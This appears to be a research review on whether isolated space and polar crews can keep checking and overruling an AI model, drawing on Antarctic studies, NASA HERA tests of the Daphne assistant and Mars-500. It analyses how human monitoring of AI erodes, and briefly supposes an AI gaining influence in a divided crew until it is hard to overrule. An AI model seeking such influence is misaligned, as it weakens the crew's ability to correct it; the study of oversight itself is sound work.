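At Concordia, crew members tended to report more conflict and suspicion, less cohesion and poorer performance in periods when they had more contact with others than was usual for them. The University of Zurich's *Too Much Proximity May Affect Team Well-Being* mentions as a possible explanation that lonely people sought out company and got little from it. The sensors that measured contact can't show whether this is right, because they recorded heated arguments the same way as friendly chats and counted work as well as free time.

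It is unclear whether contact rose or fell over the winter. In their results, Cantisani and colleagues report that people's daily contact time was lower in month 9 than in month 1, but they write in their discussion that contact tended to increase. If it did increase, it may be correlated with conflict only because both rose over the same months. If it fell while conflict rose, those trends alone would have produced a negative correlation, which makes the positive one harder to explain.

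Crew members also took their sensors off. About 40% of the daily records from worn sensors showed no contact, compared with about 10% of those from sensors fixed to the walls. The station's research doctor noticed that some crew members left theirs off on purpose, sometimes while keeping to themselves. If crew members under strain did this most, removing the sensors should have weakened the link between contact and conflict, so it probably did not create that link.

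Crew members spent more of their contact time with people of their own nationality, French or Italian, most of all in month 9. Nationality may not be the whole reason, since Cantisani and colleagues suggest that jobs, such as researcher or technician, also gave people a group to identify with. Concordia may be unusually prone to this kind of split because two countries run it and supply most of its crew. Cantisani and colleagues cite a comparison of three crews at the South Pole, which found that social networks developed very differently from one year to the next, so a winter does not have to end in factions.

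An older report on scientists and US Navy personnel at Antarctic stations, *Small Group Structure and Performance in Extreme Environments*, also found that a person's work role helped determine their social relationships and effectiveness, and that cooperation deteriorated somewhat over the winter. In *On The Ice*, Palinkas describes the "microcultures" of polar crews, which influence how people behave and perform. If technicians and scientists form separate circles, the technician who services the scrubbers may be outside the circle of the people who have to believe what that technician says.

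Cantisani and colleagues suggest that someone in regular contact with everybody may end up caught between factions. That person would be well placed to pass on doubts about the AI from one side to the other, but might be reluctant to get into another quarrel.

There is less evidence about leaders. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) cites a study in which people whom station commanders rated "exceptionally well adapted" did more to manage their own emotions than less well adapted colleagues did, and had fewer health complaints. A commander who values people for not complaining might think less of a crew member who keeps questioning the AI, but this is only a guess. None of these studies measured how readily winterers contradict their leader.

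### Does mood dip in the third quarter?

Many polar researchers expect morale to be lowest in the third quarter of a stay, however long it is. The usual explanation is that people pass the halfway point and realise how much is still to come. If that is right, planners could predict when a Mars crew's morale would be lowest and avoid introducing a new version of the AI then. But in Antarctica the third quarter comes during or soon after the darkest part of the year, so a dip there might be due to the dark and the cold, and a Mars crew would not necessarily have one.

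The largest body of evidence is against a third-quarter peak in bad mood. *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (Hawkes and Norris, 2017) combined 21 studies with 1,826 participants. Negative mood did not peak in August and September, which the paper treated as the third quarter, and it was higher at the start of a stay than at the end. Sletten and colleagues did not find this peak at the Australian stations either. Tension, anger and fatigue increased there, but this seemed to depend more on time spent in Antarctica than on the season.

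Some evidence points to a psychological low in midwinter. Sandal and colleagues found that positive mood at Concordia dipped then, and *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol* reports higher depression and anxiety scores in midwinter than in summer at an Antarctic station. Other results suggest a steady decline. *Mental health, physical symptoms and biomarkers of stress* tracked 110 people at coastal and inland stations for nine months and found that their positive adaptation scores fell linearly.

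Some of this disagreement may come from treating good and bad mood as opposites. Hawkes and Norris analysed negative mood, so their result doesn't rule out a fall in enthusiasm or interest. In Sandal and colleagues' crews, positive mood dipped while negative mood stayed low all winter. People might become less engaged without becoming miserable, a change that questionnaires about distress would miss.

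People may also differ less than the argument suggests. *Mood fluctuation in Antarctic expeditioners* analysed 423 members of the Australian programme and found that a single pattern of rises and falls described them best. It is therefore reasonable to look for a typical course, but the low point needn't fall in the third quarter. A 2024 systematic review, *Human social isolation and stress*, still describes the third-quarter effect as controversial. It would be unwise to plan a crew's oversight around a third-quarter low, or to assume that the crew is safe afterwards.

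### Psychological hibernation

Sandal and colleagues expected people at Concordia to cope less actively in midwinter and to avoid their problems more. They gave 27 people in two winter crews a monthly questionnaire on how often they used four ways of coping: tackling problems directly, distracting themselves or relaxing, withdrawing, and telling themselves that things could be worse. All four, including withdrawal, fell to a low in midwinter, when positive mood was also at its lowest. They suggest that people had entered "psychological hibernation", in which they became emotionally flat and sought less stimulation.

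Sandal and colleagues think that psychological hibernation may be a healthy response, because if nothing can be done about the dark, it makes sense to save energy until it passes. The University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of 'psychological hibernation', study finds* adds that people in this state may be slow to react to changing conditions, although this is less dangerous in modern stations than it used to be. Sandal and colleagues did not test how the crews reacted to emergencies and call for research on this.

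The questionnaires give two hints relevant to oversight. The positive mood scale includes ratings of how alert and attentive people feel, as well as how enthusiastic or proud, so part of the midwinter dip may be a loss of alertness. The tendency to tackle problems directly hardly recovered. Its correlation with the month of the stay was −0.30 over the first four months and only 0.04 over the last five, whereas the correlation for positive mood went from −0.22 to 0.40. The crew's mood may have recovered before their habit of tackling problems did.

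Hibernation isn't the only possible explanation. A station is quieter in midwinter, and people with fewer problems have less need for coping strategies. Sandal and colleagues point out that low scores for negative mood may also mean people were reluctant to admit distress. But if a crew does become emotionally flat, outsiders could find it hard to notice. Its members would quarrel little and report no great unhappiness, but they might let a slightly odd recommendation from the AI pass because following it up seemed like too much trouble.

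### Sleep and the body clock

The body keeps its own clock of roughly 24 hours, which light resets each day. In a polar winter the light is weak and the clock tends to run late, but the working day still starts at the usual time. At the Australian stations most people began work between 7.30 and 8 a.m., when some of their body clocks were still in the middle of the night.

Sletten and colleagues used sleep diaries and monthly urine samples to check whether people's sleep was in step with their body clocks. The samples showed when each person's melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night, peaked. If the peak fell outside the hours of sleep, the researchers counted the person as sleeping at the wrong time. This happened at least once to 34 of 50 people, and those 34 slept at the wrong time on about 19% of their analysed nights. They slept 6.1 hours on those nights, compared with 7.3 when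 their sleep and body clock were in step.

The winterers reported sleeping an average of 7.2 hours a night, but 41% of their nights were shorter than seven hours and 19% were shorter than six. They may have overestimated their sleep, because the 23 people who wore wrist monitors averaged about 6.5 hours. Their scores on two memory tests fell the longer they had been awake, and were also lower during their biological night.

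If bad nights came independently to each person in a crew of four with the same sleep habits, at least one person would have slept less than six hours on about 57% of mornings, and all four on only about one morning in 700. The crew would therefore nearly always have somebody rested enough to check the AI, provided it knew who that was. But bad nights are not entirely independent, because a blizzard or a false alarm keeps everyone up, and a real fault may well follow.

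The winterers slept unevenly for six months, whereas the tired people who checked an aid's diagnoses carefully in the laboratory experiments had missed only one night's sleep. Sletten and colleagues didn't ask winterers to check diagnoses, so it is unknown whether that extra care lasts through a winter. They do cite earlier trials in which brighter or bluer light at Antarctic stations helped realign people's body clocks, so some of the problem is treatable.

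### Running a life-support system through the winter

*Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (Sauer, 1997) came closest to testing how winterers supervise automation. The experiment was part of a doctoral thesis that Hockey supervised, and appears to be the one that Sauer, Hockey and Wastell published in 1999. Sixteen men (ten scientists and six technical staff) from a French expedition of 32 ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system at intervals during eight months on the Antarctic coast. The task was much like the one in the Berlin sleep experiment.

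Each session lasted half an hour. The software normally kept the cabin air within limits, but two of its automatic controllers failed in easy trials and four in hard ones. The participant had to work out which had failed and do their job by hand. He also had to acknowledge alarms and file status reports at set times.

The group as a whole did not get worse over the winter. The time that the cabin air spent outside its limits showed no trend, while participants made fewer wrong diagnoses, answered alarms faster and rated their effort slightly lower. The technicians used more and more of the simulated supplies to keep the air breathable, while the scientists used less. The technicians' pattern looks a little like Hockey's latent decrements, in which people maintain the main result but do worse at something less visible.

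The difference between scientists and technicians was far larger than any change over time. Scientists got 4.4% of diagnoses wrong, and technicians got 28.4% wrong. The scientists also controlled the cabin air better, and their lead grew when four controllers failed instead of two. Sauer thinks the scientists probably had greater mental ability, but also suggests that some technicians saw little point in a task unrelated to their work. Sauer could not check either explanation.

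If the gap does reflect ability, a crew could look evenly matched on ordinary days but have only one or two people who can take over from the AI in an emergency. If it reflects motivation, the technicians would presumably pay more attention to a real life-support system.

The lack of a general decline is weaker evidence than it seems. The participants had only two or three training sessions, so they should have improved with practice, and steady scores could hide a decline. Sauer thinks the sessions, up to two months apart, were more likely too infrequent for practice to help much. Too few people completed the session before the expedition to provide a baseline, and the study had no control group at home. Judging by the reported statistics, the main performance analyses covered only 13 of the 16 men.

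The experiment also tested only part of an override. The failed controllers made no recommendations and each man worked alone, so nobody had to reject bad advice or persuade a colleague. The experiment is evidence that people can still find a fault and do the work by hand after months of isolation, but it didn't measure how often they looked at the underlying data. Sauer did measure this in a simulated space mission of 135 days, and monitoring tended to decline as the mission went on.

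Other work suggests that manual skill lasts only if people practise. *Assessment of the effects of isolation confinement and hypoxia* (2021) reports that in Antarctica, monthly refresher sessions kept performance on a spacecraft docking simulator satisfactory, while sessions every three months did not. Isolation and thin air made the loss worse. Skill in running a life-support system may last longer. When Sauer retested 17 people after eight months without practice, they took 20% longer to diagnose faults but were not significantly less accurate. But they made more control errors than before on the faults they had trained for, and a crew with half an hour to act can't easily spare the extra diagnosis time.

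### Crews that do well

Many people are also glad to have spent a winter in Antarctica. *Psychology in the Antarctic* lists the enjoyment of overcoming challenges, better social relationships and time to reflect among the benefits, and describes strong attachments between winterers. Sandal and colleagues cite similar reports of personal growth and improved health.

People's choices partly support this. Nine of the 27 people in Sandal and colleagues' crews had wintered in Antarctica before, as had 37% of those who answered a first survey at the Australian stations. Those who returned are unlikely to have hated it, but these figures leave out anyone who hated it and stayed away. In September, when cohesion at the Australian stations was lowest, more than half of respondents still described their team as at least moderately cohesive.

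These accounts are consistent with the surveys, since people can quarrel in August and remember the winter fondly a year later, and a crew can have both close friendships and feuds. A crew member with doubts about an AI could raise them first with a close friend on the station.

### Too united to speak, or too divided to listen

A winter in isolation seems able to damage oversight in two opposite ways. One crew may grow so close that nobody wants to spoil the mood by objecting, as Janis would have predicted. Another may split, so that people object freely but the others attribute their objections to temper, nationality or dislike of the commander. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested how a crew with an AI teammate responds when someone doubts the AI.

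Both crews could fail equally often. Suppose that in the united crew, a person who notices an error speaks up 30% of the time, and the others believe them 90% of the time. In the divided crew, suppose the person speaks up 90% of the time and the others believe them 30% of the time. With these invented numbers, each crew accepts that a noticed error is real 27% of the time. A private vote could help the united crew but would do little for the divided one, where everyone has already heard the doubt and half have dismissed it. The divided crew needs a test of the flow sensor that both sides will accept.

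An AI might also gain influence in a divided crew because it belongs to neither side. After seven months of arguments, the crew may feel that accepting the AI's diagnosis, as some of the deadlocked online groups did, is the only way to settle a dispute without one side giving in to the other. A crew that uses the AI to settle disputes will find it hard to overrule it.

The evidence that isolation divides crews is stronger than the evidence that it makes them too united. Researchers surveyed crews repeatedly through the winter at Concordia and the Australian stations and found that conflict rose. The accounts of close friendship give little evidence of whether friends keep quiet for each other's sake, and later studies offer little support for Janis's claim about cohesion. But both could happen in the same crew. If contact at Concordia reflects friendship, the crew ended the winter as two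 circles of friends, and someone with a doubt might hesitate to raise it in their own circle and be ignored by the other. In a crew of four that had split into pairs, the fourth astronaut would have to convince a friend, and the other two would no longer be listening.

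## Simulated space missions: crews working with AI and software aids

Polar stations are really isolated, but their crews seldom have an AI to supervise. NASA can combine confinement with an AI in HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, a mock spacecraft at Johnson Space Center in Houston. NASA's *Mission Success* describes a typical stay, in which four people spend 45 days on a simulated journey to Mars. The crews are professionals such as engineers, pilots and nurses, and they take part in many experiments at once, including some on sleep loss. They also know that they are in Houston and that nobody will let the air become unsafe, even if an alarm goes off.

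HERA crews have used an AI assistant to diagnose faults and scheduling software to plan their own days. The assistant helped students in a laboratory, but it gave HERA crews no clear advantage. It was nearly always right, so the HERA tests provide little evidence about whether an isolated crew would catch a wrong diagnosis.

### Daphne in the laboratory and in HERA

Daphne compares readings from the life-support system with their normal ranges. When some go out of range, it looks for known faults that produce the same pattern and suggests a repair procedure. For example, high carbon dioxide with low oxygen might mean the carbon dioxide removal unit has failed.

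In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), 12 people with technical backgrounds each had two sessions of five simulated faults, one session with Daphne and one without.

| Average per session | With Daphne | Without Daphne |
|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation | 5.2 | 4.4 |

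The differences in faults resolved and workload were clearly significant, while the difference in awareness narrowly missed significance. Awareness is also the hardest of the three to interpret because people rated their own, and someone who has just read a confident but wrong diagnosis may feel well informed.

In HERA, crew members used Daphne both alone and together. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, 2022) describes the first mission, in late 2021. Each crew member worked alone on six faults, using Daphne for three, and then the whole crew worked on six harder ones, again using Daphne for three. According to an article from Texas A&M Engineering, whose researchers built Daphne, the assistant made no significant difference to how long faults took to resolve. The article reports eight crews, whereas Josan counts four missions and 16 people.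 Either sample is small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

Daniel Selva, who leads the project, suggested reasons for the difference in a 2025 interview with the podcast This Week in Space. The HERA crews had more training and more time with the equipment. They also had a better alternative to Daphne than the students did. The students working without Daphne had a manual of about ten pages, but the HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, based on space station practice, that listed each fault's warning signs and the procedure for fixing it. For a familiar fault, reading the chart may be as quick as consulting an assistant.

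Selva therefore expects assistants to be most useful for complex or unknown faults. That is plausible, but these are also the faults on which the AI is hardest to oversee. A crew can check Daphne's diagnosis of a familiar fault against the chart in seconds, but has much less to check it against when the fault is not on the chart.

### Trust in an assistant that was nearly always right

Selva said that people started with different levels of trust in Daphne, but their trust tended to grow fairly quickly. The researchers had not varied Daphne's accuracy in HERA, and Daphne nearly always gave the right answer. People had good reason to trust it more, so the growth in trust was probably not trust drift.

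But the crew had not seen enough of Daphne's diagnoses to know how reliable they were. Under the first mission's plan, a crew member used Daphne on three faults alone and three with the group. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten would still get all six right about 53% of the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). A crew could see no errors in a 45-day mission and still not be able to tell an excellent assistant from one that would give a wrong diagnosis every few months on the way to Mars.

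Josan reports average trust scores of 26.0 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a group. The students in the laboratory, who all worked alone, averaged 30.7. Each average has a standard error of about three points, so these differences could be due to chance. If trust did rise in the group sessions, working with colleagues is only one possible reason. Those sessions also came later, after people had seen Daphne succeed, and involved harder faults, which may have made its help more welcome.

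Some of the more reluctant users were commercial pilots, at least one of whom was the mission commander. Selva said they felt responsible and wanted to keep control. In the cockpit experiments, pilots who felt accountable checked more, so their reluctance may be useful. It could also lead a commander to reject a correct diagnosis, and the HERA tests did not measure which was more likely.

The first version of Daphne relied on telemetry and also could not take in a crew member's observations, according to *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* by Dutta, Josan and colleagues. The astronaut who suspected the flow sensor could have told the other three people, but not the assistant. Dutta and colleagues planned a version that would ask for such evidence. If the readings fitted either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor, it would ask someone to look at the filter and would revise its diagnosis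 based on the answer.

Testing in HERA also revealed problems that had not appeared in the laboratory. The researchers gave up on Daphne's voice interface there because speech recognition got much worse, probably due to echoes inside the habitat, and because people handling equipment needed a way to talk to it without using their hands. This is a reason for caution about laboratory results, since a crew member who can easily question an AI at a desk may find it much harder while holding a panel open.

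### When the assistant is wrong or unsure

In a later experiment, the Daphne team assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*). Each person completed one session in which the assistant explained its recommendations and one in which it did not.

The assistant's accuracy significantly affected people's performance, workload and confidence in their answers, but had no significant effect on their trust in it. Explanations increased trust as well as performance, confidence and awareness of the situation. If this pattern is real, people's trust depended more on whether the assistant gave reasons than on how often it was right, which in Lee and See's terms is poor resolution.

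The evidence that accuracy doesn't affect trust is weak, though. With three equal groups, there would be only ten people at each level of accuracy. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of that size, the difference has to be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large. Selva told This Week in Space that in later studies, which varied Daphne's accuracy, trust went up and down depending on whether Daphne got the answer right. Both results could be true if trust falls after an error and recovers after a few correct answers, which would leave little difference in a questionnaire at the end of a session.

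Explanations can improve people's average performance without improving oversight. They might help people reject wrong diagnoses, but they might instead persuade people to accept more of the correct ones. An explanation that makes correct advice more convincing may also make a mistake more convincing, so an isolated crew would need to know how people respond to wrong diagnoses in particular.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment on cases in which the assistant's diagnosis was uncertain. The experiment compared basic explanations, which described likelihoods in words, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did significantly worse when the diagnosis was very uncertain, and the advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases.

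One possible reason is that people can combine a number with what they already know. In an invented example, the AI gives a 55% chance that the scrubber's valve has failed and a 45% chance that the flow sensor is bad. The astronaut who serviced the unit remembers the sensor behaving oddly, which is twice as likely with a bad sensor as with a failed valve. The odds of a bad sensor rise from 45:55 to 90:55, a probability of about 62%, so the crew should now suspect the sensor more. If the AI had only called a valve failure "likely", the crew could not have done this calculation. The method fails if the AI is very confident in a wrong diagnosis.

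### Crews that plan their own day

Astronauts normally follow a schedule that a large team on the ground has written. On a distant mission they would have to rearrange it themselves, and NASA has tested a program called Playbook for this. The user drags activities onto a timeline, and Playbook highlights in red any activity that breaks a rule, such as one that needs equipment somebody else is using.

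In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski had 31 people use Playbook to either build a day's schedule or rearrange an existing one, nine times each. Trust in Playbook averaged 5.9 out of 7. It was correlated with how people rated the experience of using Playbook, including its attractiveness (0.69), efficiency (0.64) and novelty (0.51). It was not significantly correlated with workload, scheduling experience or scores on a questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust automation.

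Part of this link may come from overlap between the questionnaires. The usability ratings included dependability, and the trust questionnaire also asked whether the system was dependable. That overlap doesn't explain the link with attractiveness or novelty, which may arise because people who like a program rate it highly on everything.

Marquez and colleagues see usability as a promising way to promote trust, and suggest that user-friendly features might help calibrate it. But Playbook was equally reliable for everyone, so its reliability can't explain why some people trusted it more. If a pleasant display increases trust by itself, it will do so for an unreliable system too. A crew with an attractive, easy-to-use AI might check it less than a crew with a clumsy one that makes the same number of mistakes.

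HERA crews seem quite willing to change a plan. *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) presents preliminary results from HERA's sixth campaign, in which crews rescheduled about one in four of the activities they were free to move. About half of the changes in start time were 30 minutes or less, and about a sixth were five minutes or less. The number of changes varied by crew role and mission, but personality, age and a general liking for autonomy did not significantly predict who made them.

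In a sense these crew members were overriding a plan, but doing so was easy. They could tell they were running late without diagnosing anything, moving an activity was quick, and mission planners had given permission in advance. Someone who doubts an AI's diagnosis of a life-support scrubber has none of these advantages, so a crew that freely edits its timetable may still hesitate to overrule the AI.

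Playbook also has two aids for building a schedule. Suggested Fixes proposes a change to remove a rule violation, and No-Go Zones marks times when an activity should not be scheduled. In the sixth campaign, eight of 16 crew members had scheduling aids when they planned a full day for everyone. They finished 20% faster and left 33% fewer violations than the eight without aids, but neither difference was statistically significant.

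*Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025) examines the No-Go Zones in the next campaign, in which crews planned eight of their 45 days instead of four. Violation counts are an incomplete measure of oversight because Playbook can only count violations of rules it contains. If a rule is missing, the forbidden time looks free. A user who has learned to put activities wherever there is no warning would then make an omission error, and the study would record no violation. To detect such errors, researchers would have to leave out a rule that the crew knows and see whether anyone notices.

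### Leadership late in a mission

When crew members disagree about an AI, it matters whether they agree on who is in charge. *Leading the Crew to Mars* (Lungeanu, DeChurch and colleagues, 2025) examined whom crew members saw as leaders in 13 HERA crews between 2016 and 2020. The official commander was the most likely to be seen as a leader, but often shared that role with others. In every crew, leadership was shared at some times and hierarchical at others.

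Five crews also had a period when members recognised no single person as the leader. Lungeanu and colleagues call this fragmented leadership and found it was most likely in the last quarter of the mission. Shared leadership was most common on the first and last days. It was also most common in the campaign for which NASA had removed the habitat's interior walls, though other differences between campaigns may have contributed.

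In a crew with fragmented leadership, a junior member might find it easier to speak up about overriding the AI, since there is no accepted leader to contradict. But if the crew then disagreed about the diagnosis, nobody would have the standing to settle it. The commander would still have formal authority, but the other three might not accept an order to switch the AI off.

It is unclear whether leadership would fragment near the end of a three-year mission. The last quarter of a HERA stay begins around day 34, less than two weeks before the crew leaves. If leadership fragments because people are about to go home, a Mars crew might be safe for two years, but if it fragments after about five weeks together, they might face the problem for most of the trip. The sample is also small, and five crews out of 13 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 68%.

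Lungeanu and colleagues studied who was seen as a leader, which is only indirect evidence about how well a crew makes decisions. Researchers at Northwestern University have been studying team performance in mock missions more directly, to predict how isolation and confinement will affect it. According to *Astronauts Struggle with Finishing Tasks on Mock Space Missions*, NASA wants crews to develop shared mental models, meaning a common understanding of their work, without falling into groupthink. For oversight, it would be useful to track whether crew members still offer different diagnoses in the sixth week. Tracking decision speed would not be enough, because a crew that agrees faster may have learned to work together or may have stopped looking for alternatives.

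### A 135-day mission

Forty-five days may be too short for checking habits to weaken. In *Maintenance of complex performance during a 135-day spaceflight simulation*, Sauer, Wastell and Hockey (1999) studied a mission three times as long, using a simulated life-support system of the kind Sauer also took to Antarctica.

Participants tended to monitor the system less as the mission went on, as Hockey's model of latent decrements would predict. This is some of the most relevant evidence that checking can decline over months of confinement, because the researchers recorded which information people looked at instead of asking how much they trusted the system.

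The decline may reflect practice rather than complacency, because practised people may stop opening readings they rarely need, as students in the life-support simulator did. To tell efficiency from neglect, researchers would need a fault that appears only in the readings people have stopped opening. The participants also knew they were not breathing the cabin air shown on the screen, so they had less reason to keep checking it than a real crew would.

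### What astronauts say they want

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of NASA's astronaut and analog astronaut offices, completed by 25 of the 123 people invited. None of the respondents favoured letting an AI make decisions fully autonomously. They generally preferred it to act as an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, and nearly all wanted a human override always available.

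Depending on the scenario, up to 92% of them also wanted the system to be at least 99% free of errors, and up to 84% wanted its decisions to be fully explainable. One scenario resembled the scrubber case, with carbon dioxide rising after the main scrubber failed, except that a backup was already running.

Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points for 25 responses from a group of 123. That figure assumes a random sample, but these people chose to respond and may have had stronger views than those who didn't. None of the respondents wanted full autonomy, but some of the wider group may have. If 11 of the 123 had favoured it, a random sample of 25 would still have missed all of them about 7% of the time.

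The written comments were more varied. One respondent wrote that a human crewmate who made things up as confidently as current AI does would lose their place early in training. Another would accept an AI that couldn't explain every decision if it had been shown to outperform people. A third wanted the AI's software frozen before launch, so that the version on board would stay identical to the one on the ground. Freezing it would help the crew calibrate their trust, because what they learned about the software in training would still apply. But the software could still become less accurate as the equipment aged.

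These preferences are useful to designers, but they don't predict how carefully the same people would check an AI after six months. The survey asked who should have the final say, and a crew can keep the final say while approving every recommendation without opening the data. People answering a survey about AI in emergencies are also thinking about failure, but by the middle of a mission they would mostly have seen the system work.

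The reliability the crews asked for would make checking harder to sustain. A crew that receives ten recommendations a day from a system that is right 99% of the time will meet an error about once every ten days. If each check takes three minutes, the crew will spend about five hours on checks for each error it finds. Crew members might sincerely want to supervise the AI and still decide that the next recommendation is probably fine.

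Students who followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid in the life-support simulator had usually missed the contrary evidence rather than chosen to defer to the aid. A person can make this mistake while strongly favouring human control, and never realise that they have failed to exercise it.

Attitudes can matter. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that monitoring was still their job made fewer errors. Survey questions about how responsible astronauts would feel for a mistake by the AI might therefore predict their checking better than questions about who should be in charge. Researchers would still have to compare the answers with what the astronauts actually looked at.

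### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to plant a wrong AI recommendation late in a long isolated mission and measure whether the crew caught it. No published study appears to have done this. Daphne's HERA tests come closest in setting, with real crews, several weeks of confinement and an AI that diagnosed life-support faults, but the tests included no planted errors. The 2025 experiment by Dutta and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy, but over two sessions with people who were not isolated. The 135-day simulation measured monitoring over months, but it tested how people worked with an automated control system, not how a crew decided whether to believe an AI's advice.

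One obstacle to testing whether crews catch fewer planted errors late in a mission is the number of crews required. If crews caught 80% of the errors in the first week and 50% in the last, researchers would need to test about 39 crews early and another 39 late to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a drop. At four HERA missions a year, the experiment would take almost 20 years.

Testing each crew both early and late in a mission would take fewer missions, but the early error would bias the late test. Students who had seen the life-support aid fail once were less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis, and a crew would probably react the same way. Testing crew members separately would reduce the total to about 20 missions, or five years, if their results were independent. But each member would have to keep the error secret from the three crewmates they live with, and the experiment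 would no longer show whether one person with a doubt could persuade the others.

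## When contact with the outside is delayed or cut

Crews in simulated missions can usually talk to mission control, but some researchers have delayed the replies or had crews plan their own work. The delays slowed joint work and frustrated people, while planning their own work often improved crews' moods. In two long simulations in Moscow, crews told mission control less about their problems as time went on. A crew that does this on a real mission could lose much of its ability to appeal to outsiders, even with a working radio.

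### Fifty seconds on the space station

Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 experiments for NASA in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*. Only 15 were relevant to spaceflight and measured the effects of communication delay, and only one of those 15 took place in space.

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes that trial. Three astronauts and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay each way on voice, text and video. According to Karasinski and colleagues, the crew reported significantly lower well-being and worse communication on the delayed tasks, and the delays were associated with stress and frustration.

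The tasks themselves may explain part of this. Three of the six tasks without a delay were scientific experiments, while the delayed ones included maintaining a spacesuit and replacing broken equipment. Repairs may be more frustrating than experiments.

The trial also hardly limited the crew's ability to appeal to the ground. An answer could arrive in under two minutes, and every task lasted at least an hour. The delay didn't apply to telemetry, so the ground could watch the station's systems live. Managers suggested a 50-second delay because it would not put the station at risk, and they were wary of including dangerous tasks. The astronauts wanted a harder test, with complex and time-critical work such as emergency scenarios. One suggested delaying messages for a whole day, to see how it feels "when the crew gets behind, and more behind".

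### Late advice and no advice

A communication delay can slow a repair without making it worse. In a 2014 laboratory experiment that Karasinski and colleagues summarise, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures when their messages were delayed, mainly when they spoke instead of typing. But the teams without a delay may have been more likely to make the wrong repair, perhaps because waiting for a reply gave the other teams time to think. If so, a short delay might help a crew that is about to accept an AI's wrong diagnosis, provided the fault leaves them time to wait.

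A longer delay can also make the people giving advice calmer. In a field simulation of Mars exploration, the support team made more frantic decisions with a five-minute delay than with a ten-minute one. At five minutes they hurried because they felt they could still influence what the explorers were doing. A crew may therefore get its most rushed advice when an answer can only just arrive in time.

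Delays also cause misunderstandings. ESA quotes an aquanaut from one of NASA's undersea missions, who said the crew and mission control had been "talking past each other". They had mistaken answers to one question for answers to another, and noticed only when they reviewed the exchanges afterwards. In the scrubber case, the crew might ask whether to trust the flow sensor and then, ten minutes later, whether to shut the scrubber down. If a single "yes" comes back, they could apply it to the wrong question.

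Training seems to help crews communicate across a delay. In *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, Mosier and Fischer (2023) tested rules for delayed conversations in simulated missions. Crews trained in such rules rated their exchanges with mission control about as effective on delayed days as on other days, while untrained crews rated them considerably lower. Mission control staff said the delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew, which would matter if a junior astronaut appealed to them against a commander.

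Late advice is still much better than none. If the crew shuts down the good scrubber after 25 minutes, a reply at 40 minutes can't prevent the mistake, but the crew can learn from it that the AI was wrong. They can then switch the unit back on, if they are still able to, and adjust how much they trust the AI. A crew with no contact may survive the mistake without ever discovering it.

Few experiments compare late advice with no advice. In simulated medical emergencies, crews who could consult a flight surgeon in real time did better clinically than crews with only checklists, although they were not significantly quicker to treat the patient. The comparison did not measure how much the surgeon's advice would help if it arrived 40 minutes late.

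### Crews that did better with less direction

*High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2010) covers six men in a Moscow simulator and 18 people in a mock mission control. For the first ten weeks, mission control wrote the crew's schedule and talked to them in real time. For the last five weeks, the crew planned its own work, and communication had a 40-minute delay.

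The crew reported better moods and more control over their work in the second period. They met the mission's goals, and their ratings of work performance stayed about the same overall. Mission control staff became more anxious and less sure what their job was. This is a problem for outside appeal, because a crew with a dispute needs someone outside who knows that settling it is part of their job.

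The delay and the new freedom began together, as Karasinski and colleagues point out, so it is hard to tell which improved the crew's mood. Their mood may also have improved because the second period came last, when the men could look forward to getting out. The average also hides a difference between nationalities. The four Russians' scores rose on all four measures of work performance, while the two Europeans' scores fell on all four. With only two Europeans, this difference could easily reflect their personalities rather than their nationality.

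*High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments* (Kanas, Saylor and colleagues, 2010) also reports generally better moods and more creativity when crews in an undersea habitat, at an Arctic research site and in a Mars simulation planned much of their own work. Mission control staff were again somewhat confused about their role.

*Interactive Effects of Autonomous Operations and Circadian Factors on Crew Performance* (Roma, Hursh and colleagues, 2012) summarises laboratory experiments in which crews of three explored a simulated planet. In the researchers' earlier experiments, 11 such crews collected more valuable rock samples when they chose their own search plan than when mission control dictated one. The crews also reported better moods and showed weaker physical stress responses when they chose the plan. Eight of the crews did some of their missions after unexpectedly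 losing voice and text contact.

These crews probably did better because they could act on what they had just found instead of following a fixed route. The astronaut who serviced both scrubbers has similar local knowledge, and a crew used to making its own decisions may be quicker to act on it. But the missions lasted only three or four hours, and nobody gave the crews a convincing but wrong diagnosis. Roma and colleagues also found that autonomy gives a crew only limited protection from other stresses.

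Crews freed from mission control may just follow the AI instead if it takes over the planning and diagnosis that the ground used to do. The studies give good reason to let crews manage their own daily work, but they don't show that such crews are better at overruling a machine.

### Telling mission control less

The longest of these simulations was Mars-500, in which six men spent 520 days in sealed chambers in Moscow. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes how the crew came to tell mission control less about its needs and problems and to make more decisions alone. Vadim Gushin, one of the researchers, has called this pattern *psychological closing*, though the paper calls it "detachment".

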